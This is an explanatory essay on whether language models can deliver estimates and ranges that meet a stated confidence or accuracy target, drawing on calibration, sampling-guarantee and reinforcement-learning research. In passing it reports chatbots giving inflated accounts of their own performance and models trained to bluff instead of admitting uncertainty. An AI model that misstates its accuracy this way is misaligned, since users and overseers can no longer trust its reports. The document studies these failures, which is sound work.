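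They don't report testing pooling on a model. Pooling only helps if the answers vary, and a model's answers often vary very little when someone repeats a question. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B had to name one destination for a flight from Indianapolis, and at a low randomness setting it named the same one every time. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on psychology experiments, found that repeated answers from a model varied much less than answers from different people. Neither test used ranges, but if ranges repeat in the same way, pooling a hundred of them gives the user the same range as asking once.

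An appendix to the FermiEval paper suggests how a tunnel could arise. A model often works towards an estimate before giving a range, and the final range then allows only for the uncertainty that remains under the assumptions it has written down. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, quote an invented example of a person doing the same thing while estimating how many foreign cars Americans imported in 1968. The person assumes that 180 million people had about 60 million cars. If a car lasts ten years, that makes 6 million new cars a year, or say 9 million with growth. The person assumes a tenth of these are foreign, which gives 900,000, and then adds and subtracts a few hundred thousand to get a range. If foreign cars were actually 5 percent of the market, the same calculation would give 450,000, well below that range.

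If this were the main cause, we might expect longer reasoning to lower coverage, but neither Hobor and colleagues nor Qin and Andriushchenko found this pattern. Longer reasoning may let a model try several sets of assumptions, which would lead it to consider a wider range of possibilities again.

### Wrong beliefs or wrong words

The tunnel formula assumes that the full belief is sound, but sometimes it clearly isn't. On the American health survey, for example, the models' estimates were typically far too low, and pooling more of them would not have helped.

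In other cases the model's belief may be reasonable but its written range may express that belief poorly. If so, ranges taken directly from the model's token probabilities should reach the requested level. GPT-4o-mini's came fairly close. At 90 percent, its written ranges fell 27 points short, compared with 5 points for the ranges from token probabilities. At 99 percent, the shortfalls were 35 and 9 points. Much of this model's error therefore seems to have come from turning probabilities into a written range. But the two methods also differed in how much reasoning they allowed, since the token method made the model answer immediately and the written ranges allowed some brief reasoning first. The belief itself was also partly wrong, because even with token probabilities the 99 percent ranges missed 10 percent of the time, ten times the rate the user would have allowed.

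Models are also poor at stating probabilities in general. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that when models rate their confidence from 0 to 100, most of the ratings can fall on just two or three round numbers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated their confidence in each of the four options in a multiple-choice question. Consistent ratings, even mistaken ones, would have added up to 100 percent. Instead, they totaled 135 to 243 percent when the option appeared to come from the user, and 198 to 315 percent when it appeared to be the model's own answer. The totals were too high with every way of measuring confidence that the researchers tried, so the choice of words isn't the only cause.

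Another approach is to examine the model's activations, the internal values it computes while reading its input, before it writes anything. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, series of numbers to continue, and collected 100 predictions of the next number in each series. They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict the spread of those 100 answers from the activations alone. On artificial series, the probe's 90 percent ranges contained about 91 percent of the model's answers, and its 50 percent ranges contained 48 to 53 percent. The spread of the model's answers can therefore be predicted from its activations before it writes the first digit.

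That 91 percent is a share of the model's own answers, so it doesn't measure how often the ranges contain the true values. If all of a model's answers put the renovation between 80,000 and 90,000 dollars, a perfect probe would predict that range even if the actual bill were 130,000. Piskorz and colleagues did compare the probe's central predictions with the true next numbers, and found them about as accurate as the average of 20 to 25 answers from the model. They did not report how often the probe's ranges contained the true number.

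The probe also worked less well on unfamiliar data. After training on real series, such as airline passenger numbers, its 90 percent ranges contained 88.5 percent of the model's answers on other series from the same collections and 82.1 percent on collections it had not seen in training. When a probe was trained only on artificial series, its ranges contained 67.7 percent of the model's answers on real ones. A user who relied on such a probe could get ranges that don't even match the model's own uncertainty.

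### What people do

Language models learn from human writing, and people's ranges are usually too narrow as well. Perhaps the models are copying them.

Evidence that people's ranges are too narrow goes back at least to Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, who asked people for 50 percent ranges on quantities such as American egg production in 1965. Block and Harper report that only about 33 percent of the ranges contained the truth. Alpert and Raiffa then told some participants about this result and begged them, "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (The fractiles are the ends of the range.) The share of ranges containing the truth rose to 43 percent.

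Familiarity made a large difference in Block and Harper's own experiment. They asked 100 students for 50 percent ranges. Half the ranges were for things the students had seen, such as the number of spokes in a bicycle wheel, and half were for things they had not, such as the area of Singapore. Coverage was 49 percent for the familiar quantities and 29 percent for the unfamiliar ones. Like the models that forecast the news, the students widened their ranges on harder questions, but not by enough. The top of a typical range was about four times the bottom on unfamiliar quantities, compared with less than twice on familiar ones. A printed warning against overconfidence raised coverage on the unfamiliar quantities to 38 percent.

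Soll and Klayman (2004) estimated that people's ranges were sometimes only 40 percent as wide as they needed to be. The closest match to FermiEval is *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain* (Teigen and Jørgensen, 2005), which found that the width of people's ranges hardly changed with the level of confidence requested. Participants who had just given a 90 percent range sometimes put their confidence in it at 50 percent or less, and an even smaller share of those ranges contained the truth.

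One explanation is that people want to be useful. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster describe a trade-off between being right and being informative. A builder who says a job will take between a week and two years will almost certainly be right, but the customer can't plan around his answer. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people often gave answers more precise than their required level of confidence allowed, even though they could be as vague as they liked. They did this especially when they knew little. Being allowed to say "don't know" gave them an alternative to answering too precisely.

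This has led some to object that the case for human overconfidence is overstated. If people treat a request for a 90 percent range as a request for a helpful one, we can't infer much from a low hit rate about how sure they are. Teigen and Jørgensen's participants doubted their own ranges, which supports this reading. So does Soll and Klayman's finding that people are much less overconfident when they choose between two possible answers. In one of the studies in Hu and Simmons's *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (2023), the width of American football fans' 90 percent ranges had almost no relation to whether they would bet on their predictions, while their direct ratings of confidence had some.

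The objection probably doesn't cover everything. In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) didn't ask for ranges but asked people how likely various values were, such as different commute times for a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia. People's answers were spread out about as much as real commutes are. They should have been more spread out, because people are also unsure how long commutes in Philadelphia tend to be. The participants knew that their knowledge was limited but didn't know how to allow for this in their answers. Models that used standard formulas on noisy data made a similar mistake.

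If the homeowner takes her builder's 90 percent literally, it makes no difference to her whether he is overconfident or just trying to be helpful. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because if he misunderstood the question, she can ask it differently.

It is hard to say how far copying explains the models' ranges. The flat coverage in FermiEval looks much like people's. But the models' 95 percent ranges in Hobor and colleagues' test contained the truth only 9 to 44 percent of the time, while people's 90 percent ranges contain it about half the time even in the worse results that Soll and colleagues cite. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that models' confidence responds less to the difficulty of a task than people's does.

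People and models also differ in how they judge their own performance after a task. In an experiment Bittel describes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, people lowered their estimates of their scores afterwards, but four chatbots generally didn't. Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated its score at 14.4. Copying people can't easily explain this difference. Part of the reason may be training that rewards guessing, which Kalai and colleagues describe.

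### Other ways to ask

If asking for a range leads to one that is too narrow, asking for each end separately might help. The homeowner could ask for a figure that the bill has a 95 percent chance of exceeding, and then for a figure that it has a 95 percent chance of staying below. Soll and Klayman found that separate questions of this kind modestly reduced people's overconfidence, and Teigen and Jørgensen also got wider ranges by asking separate questions.

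Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, found no such benefit, but had more success with fixed bins. They divided the possible values into intervals and asked people how likely each one was, with the probabilities adding up to 100 percent. They then built a 90 percent range from the likeliest bins. In their first experiment, 103 people in Pittsburgh forecast the high temperature a month ahead. The true temperature fell within 74 percent of the ranges people gave directly, 74 percent of those from separate questions about each end, and 88 percent of those built from bins. The ranges from bins were about a third wider than the direct ones. In a second experiment, on the temperature in Washington, bins raised coverage from 29 to 74 percent.

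These gains are large, but they are based on very few outcomes. The true temperatures were all between 67 and 73 degrees Fahrenheit in the first experiment and between 31 and 40 in the second. A hit rate from a hundred people forecasting nearly the same temperature is much weaker evidence than one from a hundred different questions.

Hu and Simmons doubt that filling in bins makes people less confident. People may put a little probability in every bin just because it is on the form, which widens the range without changing what they believe. To test this, the researchers had participants make a prediction, asked only some of them to fill in bins, and then measured everyone's confidence in the prediction the same way. Across ten studies, filling in bins usually made people more confident.

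A user who only needs the range to contain the truth can still benefit, because a wider range does so more often, whatever the person who gave it believes. But whoever sets the bins then influences the result. In the Washington experiment, the width of the ranges varied with the number of bins and the span they covered. Haran and colleagues also describe an online calculator from the American mortgage company Freddie Mac, which asked users how much their home would gain in value each year and rejected any answer below zero. Average house prices later fell by as much as 12 percent a year. If the homeowner offers a model bins for her renovation, she should include one for bills far above anything she expects.

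People also do better when they state their confidence in a range after giving it. *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts gave a low figure, a high figure and a best guess, and only then said how confident they were. Their 80 percent ranges contained the truth 68 percent of the time, which the study calls a substantial improvement on earlier results. Block and Harper found that writing down one's own best guess first reduces overconfidence, while seeing another person's guess does not.

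There is much less evidence on whether any of this works for models. Some results suggest that asking for a whole distribution works better than pooling repeated answers. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models came closer to the real spread of people's answers when they described it in one reply than when the researchers built it from many replies. *CogGym* had the same result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But both tests measured how well models estimate the differences among people, and a model that does this well might still misjudge its own uncertainty about a single number.

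*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* found that asking for a model's confidence separately from its answer reduced overconfidence on hard tasks, but the questions had right and wrong answers and did not ask for ranges. People's estimates get more accurate when they guess twice and take the average, according to research that *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) found that asking models for several estimates does not reliably remove bias. Renda and colleagues tried several ways of asking older models for a probability curve, and none made much difference. Using token probabilities helped GPT-4o-mini far more, but an ordinary chat window doesn't show them. In 2025, Epstein and colleagues could not get enough token probabilities from Anthropic's or xAI's models to try the method on those models.

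## Can a model deliver an estimate within 5 percent?

Whether a model can give the homeowner one figure within 5 percent of her final bill depends mostly on whether it can get more information. A model that can draw a sample, run a calculation or read more documents can keep working until the error is small enough, but one that can only recall or guess can't reduce its uncertainty and may be unable to get within 5 percent.

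### What a guess can support

Suppose the true value lies somewhere between L and U, both positive, and the model has to name a single figure. If the figure is too high, the relative error is worst when the truth is L. If it is too low, the error is worst when the truth is U. The best figure makes these two errors equal:

estimate = 2LU / (L + U)

worst relative error = (U − L) / (U + L)

For a range of 80,000 to 120,000 dollars, the estimate with the smallest worst-case percentage error is 96,000. It is 20 percent too high if the bill is 80,000 and 20 percent too low if the bill is 120,000. The midpoint, 100,000, could be 25 percent too high. To guarantee an error of at most 5 percent, the top of the range must be no more than 1.05/0.95 times the bottom, or about 1.105 times. A range of 95,000 to 105,000 dollars just meets this limit.

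Few forecasts have a range narrow enough to support a promise to be within 5 percent. Western Power's range for a first concept runs from half the estimate to double it, which supports a promise to be within 60 percent. GPT-5.1's range for the population of Montreal in 2027, 4.52 to 4.96 million, is narrow enough. An estimate of 4.73 million would be at most 4.6 percent off if the actual population falls in that range. City populations change slowly, and anyone can look up the current one, so they are much easier to forecast than the cost of opening up an old house.

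The formula guarantees an estimate within 5 percent only when the model's range contains the true value. If a model's 90 percent ranges contain the true value 70 percent of the time, the guarantee applies to only 70 percent of its estimates. Unaided ranges have usually been too narrow, so a narrow range is not good evidence that the model can meet a tight tolerance.

A model can also keep the 5 percent tolerance and give a lower probability of meeting it. Suppose its probability distribution for the bill is normal, with a 90 percent range of 80,000 to 120,000. An estimate of 100,000 then has about a 32 percent chance of being within 5 percent of the bill. It would be honest to give the homeowner that estimate with odds of about one in three, though they may not find it very useful.

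### Sampling until the error is small enough

Now suppose an insurer has a million claim letters and wants to know the average amount claimed. A model can read a random sample of the letters and calculate the average. The number of letters it needs is roughly

n = (z × standard deviation / (epsilon × mean))²

Here epsilon is the tolerance, and z depends on how often the estimate must be within it. If the estimate must be within the tolerance 95 percent of the time, z is 1.96. If the standard deviation of the claims equals their mean, a 5 percent tolerance requires (1.96 / 0.05)², or about 1,540 letters. Halving the tolerance to 2.5 percent would require four times as many.

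Estimating the frequency of a rare event takes a far larger sample. Suppose the insurer wants to know what share of the letters report a stolen car, and the true share is 1 percent. The standard deviation is then about ten times the mean, so the model has to read about 152,000 letters. The sample has to be this large mainly to include enough such letters, roughly 1,520. The insurer should also specify that it means 5 percent of the share and not 5 percentage points, because an answer of zero would be within 5 percentage points of the truth.

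The formula requires the mean and standard deviation, which the insurer doesn't know yet. If the model reads the letters in batches, recalculates the range after each batch, and stops as soon as the range looks narrow enough, the 5 percent bound is no longer guaranteed. Suppose 99 percent of claims are for about 100 dollars and 1 percent are for 100,000, so the average is about 1,100. The first 50 letters have a 61 percent chance of including no large claim. If they include none, the calculated range is a narrow band around 100 dollars, and the model stops with an estimate about 91 percent too low.

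Even with less extreme data, checking a 95 percent range after every batch makes it less reliable. With a fixed sample size, the range misses the true value 5 percent of the time, but repeated checks give more chances to stop when it is wrong. Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues (2026), in *ACTIS*, point out that if a test designed for one fixed sample is checked repeatedly, the chance of a false positive approaches 100 percent as sampling continues. *Query-Centric Optimization of AI Workflows via Approximate Query Processing and Proxy Models* (2026) describes a system that samples the results of an AI workflow until the range reaches a requested width. The paper warns that the range is an approximation for a fixed budget, with no guarantee after repeated inspection.

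Valid stopping rules account for the repeated checks. Empirical Bernstein stopping, for example, divides the allowed miss rate among them. It might use half of the 5 percent at the first check, a quarter at the second, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5 percent. Its range also includes an allowance for large values that haven't appeared yet. With claims of up to 100,000 dollars, this allowance is more than 24,000 dollars on each side after 50 letters, so the model would not stop at the narrow band around 100. The model stops when the top of the range is at most 1.105 times the bottom, the same condition as for a guess. The rule needs a known upper limit on the claims, and a very high limit makes it slow.

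Another kind of rule treats the test as a series of bets. Suppose a cheap model has labelled some documents, and we want to show that it agrees with a stronger model on more than 90 percent of them. We start with a stake of 1 and check documents one at a time, in random order. Each agreement multiplies the stake by 1.1, and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.1. If the true rate is exactly 90 percent, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. At lower rates, it tends to shrink. In either case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

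We can therefore check the stake after every document and stop as soon as it reaches 20. That takes 32 agreements in a row, compared with 29 for a test with a sample size fixed in advance, so being able to stop at any time adds only three documents here. Each disagreement cancels about 24 agreements. Practical versions adjust the size of each bet to the results so far. Testing every possible value this way, in both directions, also gives a range that stays valid no matter how often anyone checks it.

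### Refining a simulation

Engineers often get an estimate by simulating a physical process, such as heat passing through a wall. The program divides space into a grid and time into steps, and solves the equations approximately at each point. A finer grid or a shorter step usually makes the result more accurate but takes more computation.

To estimate the remaining error, engineers run the simulation again on a finer grid. Suppose halving the grid spacing cuts the error to a quarter, and the temperature comes out as 104 degrees on the original grid and 101 on a grid with half the spacing. The first error is then four times the second, so the 3-degree difference is three times the second error. The second result is about 1 degree too high, and the exact solution is about 100. This works only once the grid is fine enough for the error to shrink at the expected rate. It also estimates only the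 error in solving the equations. If the equations leave out a layer of insulation, the results can converge to the wrong temperature.

In *SimulCost*, Cao, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can choose settings that meet a required accuracy in 11 simulators of fluids, solids and plasmas. In each task, the model chose one setting, such as the grid spacing, the time step or the point at which a solver stops refining its answer. It succeeded if the output was close enough to a reference solution the researchers found by systematic search. The five models were GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three open-weight models, all now old.

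The models succeeded in 45 to 62 percent of the tasks on a first guess, and in 34 to 50 percent at the strictest accuracy level. In another version they had up to ten trials, and after each one they learned how far the result was from a run at finer resolution. With this feedback they succeeded in 66 to 81 percent of the tasks, and a tighter tolerance made little difference, with average success of 71 percent at the strictest level and 73 percent at the loosest.

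GPT-5, the best of the five models, failed about one task in five, even though the researchers had removed the tasks that their own search couldn't solve. In some failures, the model skipped intermediate resolutions to save computation and settled on a result that was still changing as the grid got finer. In other cases, it chose a needlessly fine grid to be safe and then made only tiny adjustments. More reasoning effort made no significant difference for GPT-5.

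The models' trial and error also used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computing as a simple scan through the possible settings. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend that the model run a search program instead of relying on its own judgement. That advice probably still holds for stronger models, because a program can apply the same check every time without stopping early. When models supplied the starting point for such a search, success rose by 8.6 percent, but the computing used doubled because their guesses were too cautious.

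### Sorting documents to a target

Many bulk tasks ask for a set of items rather than a number. In *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020) describe Stanford biologists who had about nine months of video of flowering bushes and wanted every frame with a hummingbird. Fewer than one frame in a thousand had one. The biologists wanted at least 90 percent recall, which is the share of the true matches that the search finds, and accepted at most a 5 percent chance that a search would fall short. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) points out that a recall target puts no limit on precision, which here is the share of the returned frames that show a hummingbird. A program could therefore meet the target by returning the whole video.

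Kang and colleagues' system, SUPG, first scores every frame with a model that needs little compute. A person or a model that needs more compute then labels a limited random sample, weighted toward high-scoring frames. SUPG uses these labels to choose a score threshold and returns every frame that scores above it. Earlier systems worked similarly but chose a threshold that only just met the target on the sample. In repeated runs with a 90 percent precision target, one such method returned results below 65 percent precision more than half the time. SUPG adds a margin to account for sampling error and for having compared many thresholds.

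Sampling from the data at hand also protects against changes in the data. When Kang and colleagues used the older method to set thresholds on clear photographs and then applied them to foggy ones, recall was 54 percent against a target of 95 percent. When they used SUPG, with a labelled sample drawn from the foggy photographs, recall was 100 percent.

LOTUS and BARGAIN apply this idea to text. A cheap language model judges every document and gives each judgement a confidence score. The system keeps the judgements with high scores and sends the other documents to a stronger, more expensive model. The user sets a target and a failure probability, which is the share of runs that may miss the target. *Semantic Operators* (2024), which introduced LOTUS, reports results on a fact-checking task with targets of 90 percent and a failure probability of 20 percent. LOTUS ran 1.7 times faster than a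 version without the shortcuts and reached 99.8 percent of that version's accuracy.

SUPG and LOTUS calculate their margins with a normal approximation, which is reliable only when the sample is large enough. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) presents BARGAIN, which uses the betting test instead. BARGAIN starts with a high confidence threshold and samples the documents above it until the test shows that the cheap model's answers meet the accuracy target. It then lowers the threshold and repeats this until a threshold seems to fail. With a 90 percent accuracy target, one version of BARGAIN avoided running GPT-4o, the strong model, on 37 to 59 percent of the documents in three text collections, but on only 11 percent in a collection of film scripts.

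Zeighami and colleagues also built a hard test by changing the labels of 100 images so that the cheap model's scores were misleading. SUPG missed its target in more than 75 percent of runs, when it was allowed to miss in at most 10 percent. A version of BARGAIN met the target in every run.

Two comparisons from November 2026 give conflicting results for LOTUS. Marchant and colleagues ran each system 1,000 times on 42 benchmarks, each combining a collection, a question and a cheap model. They asked for 95 percent precision and 95 percent recall with a failure probability of 5 percent. LOTUS clearly exceeded that failure rate on 90.5 percent of the benchmarks, and the lower of its precision and recall was typically 60 percent. ScaleDoc exceeded the rate on 64.3 percent of the benchmarks, although it had an easier target that combines precision and recall in one score. Neither ACTIS, the researchers'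 own system, nor an extended version of BARGAIN that handles both targets clearly exceeded the rate on any benchmark.

*Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested LOTUS, BARGAIN and ScaleDoc on ten document collections. The target was 95 percent accuracy over all documents, again with a failure probability of 5 percent. LOTUS met the target in 98.2 percent of runs. BARGAIN met it in at least 95 percent of runs in every setting, but sent more documents to the strong model than LOTUS did. ScaleDoc met it in at least 95 percent of runs on only four of the ten collections.

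The different targets probably explain much of the disagreement. If one document in a thousand is a match, a system that rejects everything is 99.9 percent accurate but has a recall of zero. Some of Marchant and colleagues' benchmarks had matches that rare, while the rarest matches in the other test made up about 6.5 percent of a collection. Under an accuracy target, every document the strong model handles also counts as correct. If the strong model handles half of the documents, the cheap model can get 10 percent of the other half wrong and the total accuracy is still 95 percent. Both groups also modified LOTUS, one to make it faster and the other to give it an accuracy target, so neither result describes the original program exactly.

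The 98.2 percent is also an average over easy and hard collections. LOTUS's misses were concentrated in a set of 489 long legal documents. If all the misses were in that set, LOTUS met the target there only about 82 percent of the time. The test let each system use a tenth of a collection to set its thresholds, which is only about 49 of the legal documents, and a normal approximation is unreliable with so few labels.

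Meeting the guarantee can use up the whole saving. On a collection of 50,000 photographs in which one in a thousand was a match, BARGAIN sent every photograph to the expensive labeller. ACTIS sent about 20 percent, because it looked for likely matches instead of sampling evenly. The default version of ACTIS relies on a large-sample approximation with added safeguards. Without those safeguards, it failed to meet its guarantee in up to 3.6 percent of the researchers' tests.

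In most of these text tests, "accuracy" means agreement with the strong model. If the strong model is right on 90 percent of the documents and the system agrees with it on 95 percent, the system might be right on only 85 percent. A user who reads "95 percent accuracy, guaranteed" could easily think the system is guaranteed to be right on 95 percent of the documents.

### Errors that a larger sample doesn't shrink

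Suppose a model reads all of the insurer's million letters and labels 12 percent of them as mentioning an injury. The estimate has no sampling error, but if the model overlooks injuries that a person would notice, the true share might be 15 percent. This error is called bias, and none of the sample-size formulas or stopping rules account for it.

A larger sample can make the ranges less reliable. If an estimate is biased by 1 point and its sampling error has a standard deviation of 2 points, its 95 percent range contains the truth about 92 percent of the time. With a sample 16 times as large, the standard deviation falls to half a point and the range becomes a quarter as wide, but the bias is still 1 point. The range now contains the truth only about 48 percent of the time, even though the estimate has become more accurate.

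Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, found this pattern in real survey data. He took small samples from a large Korean survey on media use and used them to estimate what share of each of 14 age and sex groups used services such as YouTube. One of his methods, multilevel regression with poststratification, improves the estimate for each group by borrowing information from the others. As the sample size rose from 50 to 800 people, this method's average error fell from 8.8 to 3.0 percentage points, but the share of its 95 percent ranges that contained the true value also fell, from 85.8 to 81.9 percent.

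Coverage fell further, to about 69 percent with 50 people and 52 percent with 800, when the sample came from 2024 and the true values from 2025. The larger samples gave more precise estimates for 2024 but contained no information about later changes. Kim attributes the falling coverage to ranges that narrow while the bias remains. Some of that bias may come from his set-up, because the method estimated unweighted shares while the true values used the survey's weights, and the two differ by about 2 points on average.

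Some methods got worse with more data, but one improved when the sample and the true values came from the same year. Its coverage rose from 62 to 79 percent as the sample grew. This method started from answers that Gemini had written for invented respondents and updated them with the real sample. The invented respondents were themselves biased, because none was younger than 19. The group meant to represent people aged 10 to 19 consisted entirely of 19-year-olds, so Kim could not have learned anything about 12-year-olds by generating more respondents.

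If someone can obtain a few true labels, they can measure the bias and remove it. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by combining many cheap AI labels with a small random sample of true ones. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average AI label over all items + average of (true label − AI label) over the checked items

Suppose the insurer's staff read 500 random letters and find injuries in 76 (15.2 percent), while the model had found injuries in 62 (12.4 percent). The model's share is 2.8 points too low on these letters, so the insurer adds 2.8 points to the 12 percent for the full million and gets 14.8 percent. Because the 500 letters are a random sample, the model probably makes similar mistakes on the rest. The corrected estimate is therefore unbiased even though the model's labels are not, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human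 Annotation?* (2026) explains.

The AI labels also make the estimate more precise. The 500 letters alone give a 95 percent range of about 3.1 points either way. If the staff and the model disagree on 30 of those letters, the combined estimate has a range of about 2.1 points either way. Without the model, the staff would have to read almost 1,100 letters to get the same range.

A range of 2.1 points is 14 percent of the estimate, so it doesn't meet a 5 percent tolerance. The staff would have to read about 4,200 letters to meet it, compared with about 9,000 without the model. If the model's labels were nearly random, using them could make the estimate less precise, so the full method multiplies them by a weight. With a suitable weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the true labels alone. A weight of zero removes the model's labels from the calculation.

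The correction depends on how the staff choose which letters to read. If they read only the ones the model found difficult, the average correction will be wrong for the rest. Most versions of the method also assume that earlier answers don't influence which items people check next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer versions that allow earlier answers to influence that choice.

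Sometimes there are no true labels for the cases that matter. Kim tested this by leaving one age and sex group out of the sample, measuring the bias of the invented respondents in the other groups, and using that to correct the missing one. With 50 real people, this reduced the average error from 14.4 to 9.5 points. The correction works only to the extent that the bias in the missing group resembles the bias in the others. The homeowner is in a similar position. She can learn from the final bills of other renovations that a model usually estimates too low, but not what is behind her own walls.

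## Can a model be trained to honor the number it is given?

Training could in principle make a model treat the user's number as an instruction, so nobody would have to reword the question or correct the answer afterwards. Researchers have made the most progress on accuracy targets. In October 2026, He and colleagues presented a model that declines more questions when the prompt asks for higher accuracy, which an earlier attempt had failed to do. However, its answers fall far short of the target on some subjects. No published work appears to have trained a general-purpose model to give ranges at whatever level the prompt names.

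### Making it pay to decline

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Since "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares models trained and tested this way to students who bluff in exams. In one of its examples, a DeepSeek model was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and told to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

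The paper's exam rule takes off p/(1 − p) points for a mistake, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above the target p. At a target of 90 percent, nine correct answers and one mistake add up to zero, the same as declining all ten questions.

The rule can also serve as a training reward, but if the penalty is fixed, the model learns only one target. TruthRL, an earlier method that He and colleagues describe, takes off 1 point for every mistake, which corresponds to a target of 50 percent. A user who wanted 90 percent would need a different model. One model can serve users with different targets only if the target varies during training and appears in the prompt.

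### How the target got lost

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a method called Explicit Risk Thresholding. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on maths problems. For each problem they drew a random target between 0 and 1, put it in the prompt along with the exam rule, and scored the answers by that rule. But on problems from AIME, an American maths competition, the model declined about equally often whatever the target. It declined too often even at a target of zero, where a wrong guess carries no penalty. Wu and colleagues thought that mixing so many targets made the training too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

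He and colleagues found a more specific cause in GRPO, the widely used training method behind the experiment. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's "advantage", which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it.

Suppose that a model tries a question eight times, gets it wrong six times and declines twice:

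| | Target of 50% | Target of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a mistake | −1 | −9 |
| Score for declining | 0 | 0 |
| Group average | −0.75 | −6.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.43 | 3.90 |
| Advantage of declining | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Advantage of a mistake | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The penalty is nine times as large at the higher target, but the standard deviation is too, so dividing by it cancels the difference. The same happens in any group with only two different scores. If a share s of the answers gets the higher score, the two advantages are √((1 − s)/s) and −√(s/(1 − s)), neither of which depends on p. A group in which every answer gets the same score has no effect, because no answer is above or below average.

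The target does make a difference when a group contains all three outcomes. With four correct answers, two refusals and two mistakes, the average score is 0.25 at a target of 50 percent. A refusal scores 0, which is below average, so training discourages refusing. At a target of 90 percent, the average is −1.75, so training encourages it. But such groups were rare in He and colleagues' training runs and became rarer as training went on. Sampling 16 answers per question instead of eight didn't solve the problem.

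### Responding to a target and meeting it

RLEC, the method He and colleagues propose, still subtracts the group average but no longer divides by the standard deviation. In the example above, the advantage of declining becomes 0.75 at the lower target and 6.75 at the higher one. The size of the penalty now affects training. A mistake at a target of 99 percent loses 99 points, so a few questions with very high targets could dominate the training.

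To prevent this, RLEC multiplies all three scores by (1 − p)^b. When b is 1 and the target is 90 percent, a correct answer earns 0.1 points and a mistake loses 0.9. Nine correct answers still cancel one mistake, so the break-even point stays at 90 percent, and no mistake can lose more than 1 point. But when b was 1 from the start, the model again hardly distinguished between targets. When b stayed at 0, it learned to distinguish them, but the share of questions it declined swung sharply during training. RLEC therefore raises b steadily from 0 to 1. When He and colleagues put the division back, the model's responses to different targets became nearly identical. That supports their explanation, but dropping the division isn't enough by itself, because the model also failed to distinguish targets well with b fixed at 1.

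They trained two models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 questions. Half were maths problems and half came from HotpotQA, a collection of questions about supplied paragraphs. They used a version of HotpotQA with some of the necessary paragraphs missing. They then tested the models on eight collections of maths, science and factual questions. As the target rose from 10 to 90 percent, the share of questions the smaller model declined rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent.

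The model clearly responds to the target but doesn't always meet it. Low targets are easy to meet because a model that ignored the prompt and was right 70 percent of the time would meet every target up to 70 percent. At the 90 percent target, about 19 in every 100 answers were wrong, nearly twice as many as the user allowed.

He and colleagues measure how far accuracy falls below each of ten targets, from 0 to 90 percent, and average the ten shortfalls. A target the model meets counts as a shortfall of zero. The worst possible average is 0.45. The table compares RLEC with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers.

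| Questions | Ordinary, 4B | RLEC, 4B | Ordinary, 30B | RLEC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 0.258 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.000 |
| HotpotQA (supplied paragraphs) | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.038 | 0.009 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 0.292 | 0.259 | 0.265 | 0.209 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 0.389 | 0.381 | 0.372 | 0.368 |

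The perfect result on GSM8K is weak evidence about RLEC, because the ordinary models also got more than 90 percent of those problems right and so met every target without declining any. The AIME results are much better evidence, because the larger RLEC model solved only 27 percent of the problems when it had to answer them all, yet met all ten targets by declining enough of the problems it would have gotten wrong. In a finer test on AIME problems, with targets one percentage point apart, the number of wrong answers fell much faster than the number of correct ones as the target rose. Accuracy generally met or exceeded the target, even for targets between 90 and 95 percent, which were beyond the range used in training.

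On SimpleQA-Verified, RLEC barely reduced the shortfall. The larger model's figure of 0.368 means that it was right on only about 9 percent of the questions it answered, averaged over the targets from 10 to 90 percent. RLEC made the model decline more of these questions, and its losses fell by more than half on a points system similar to the exam rule, but the answers it still gave were hardly more likely to be right. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions often come from missing facts, which leaves the model with less information for judging which questions it can answer.

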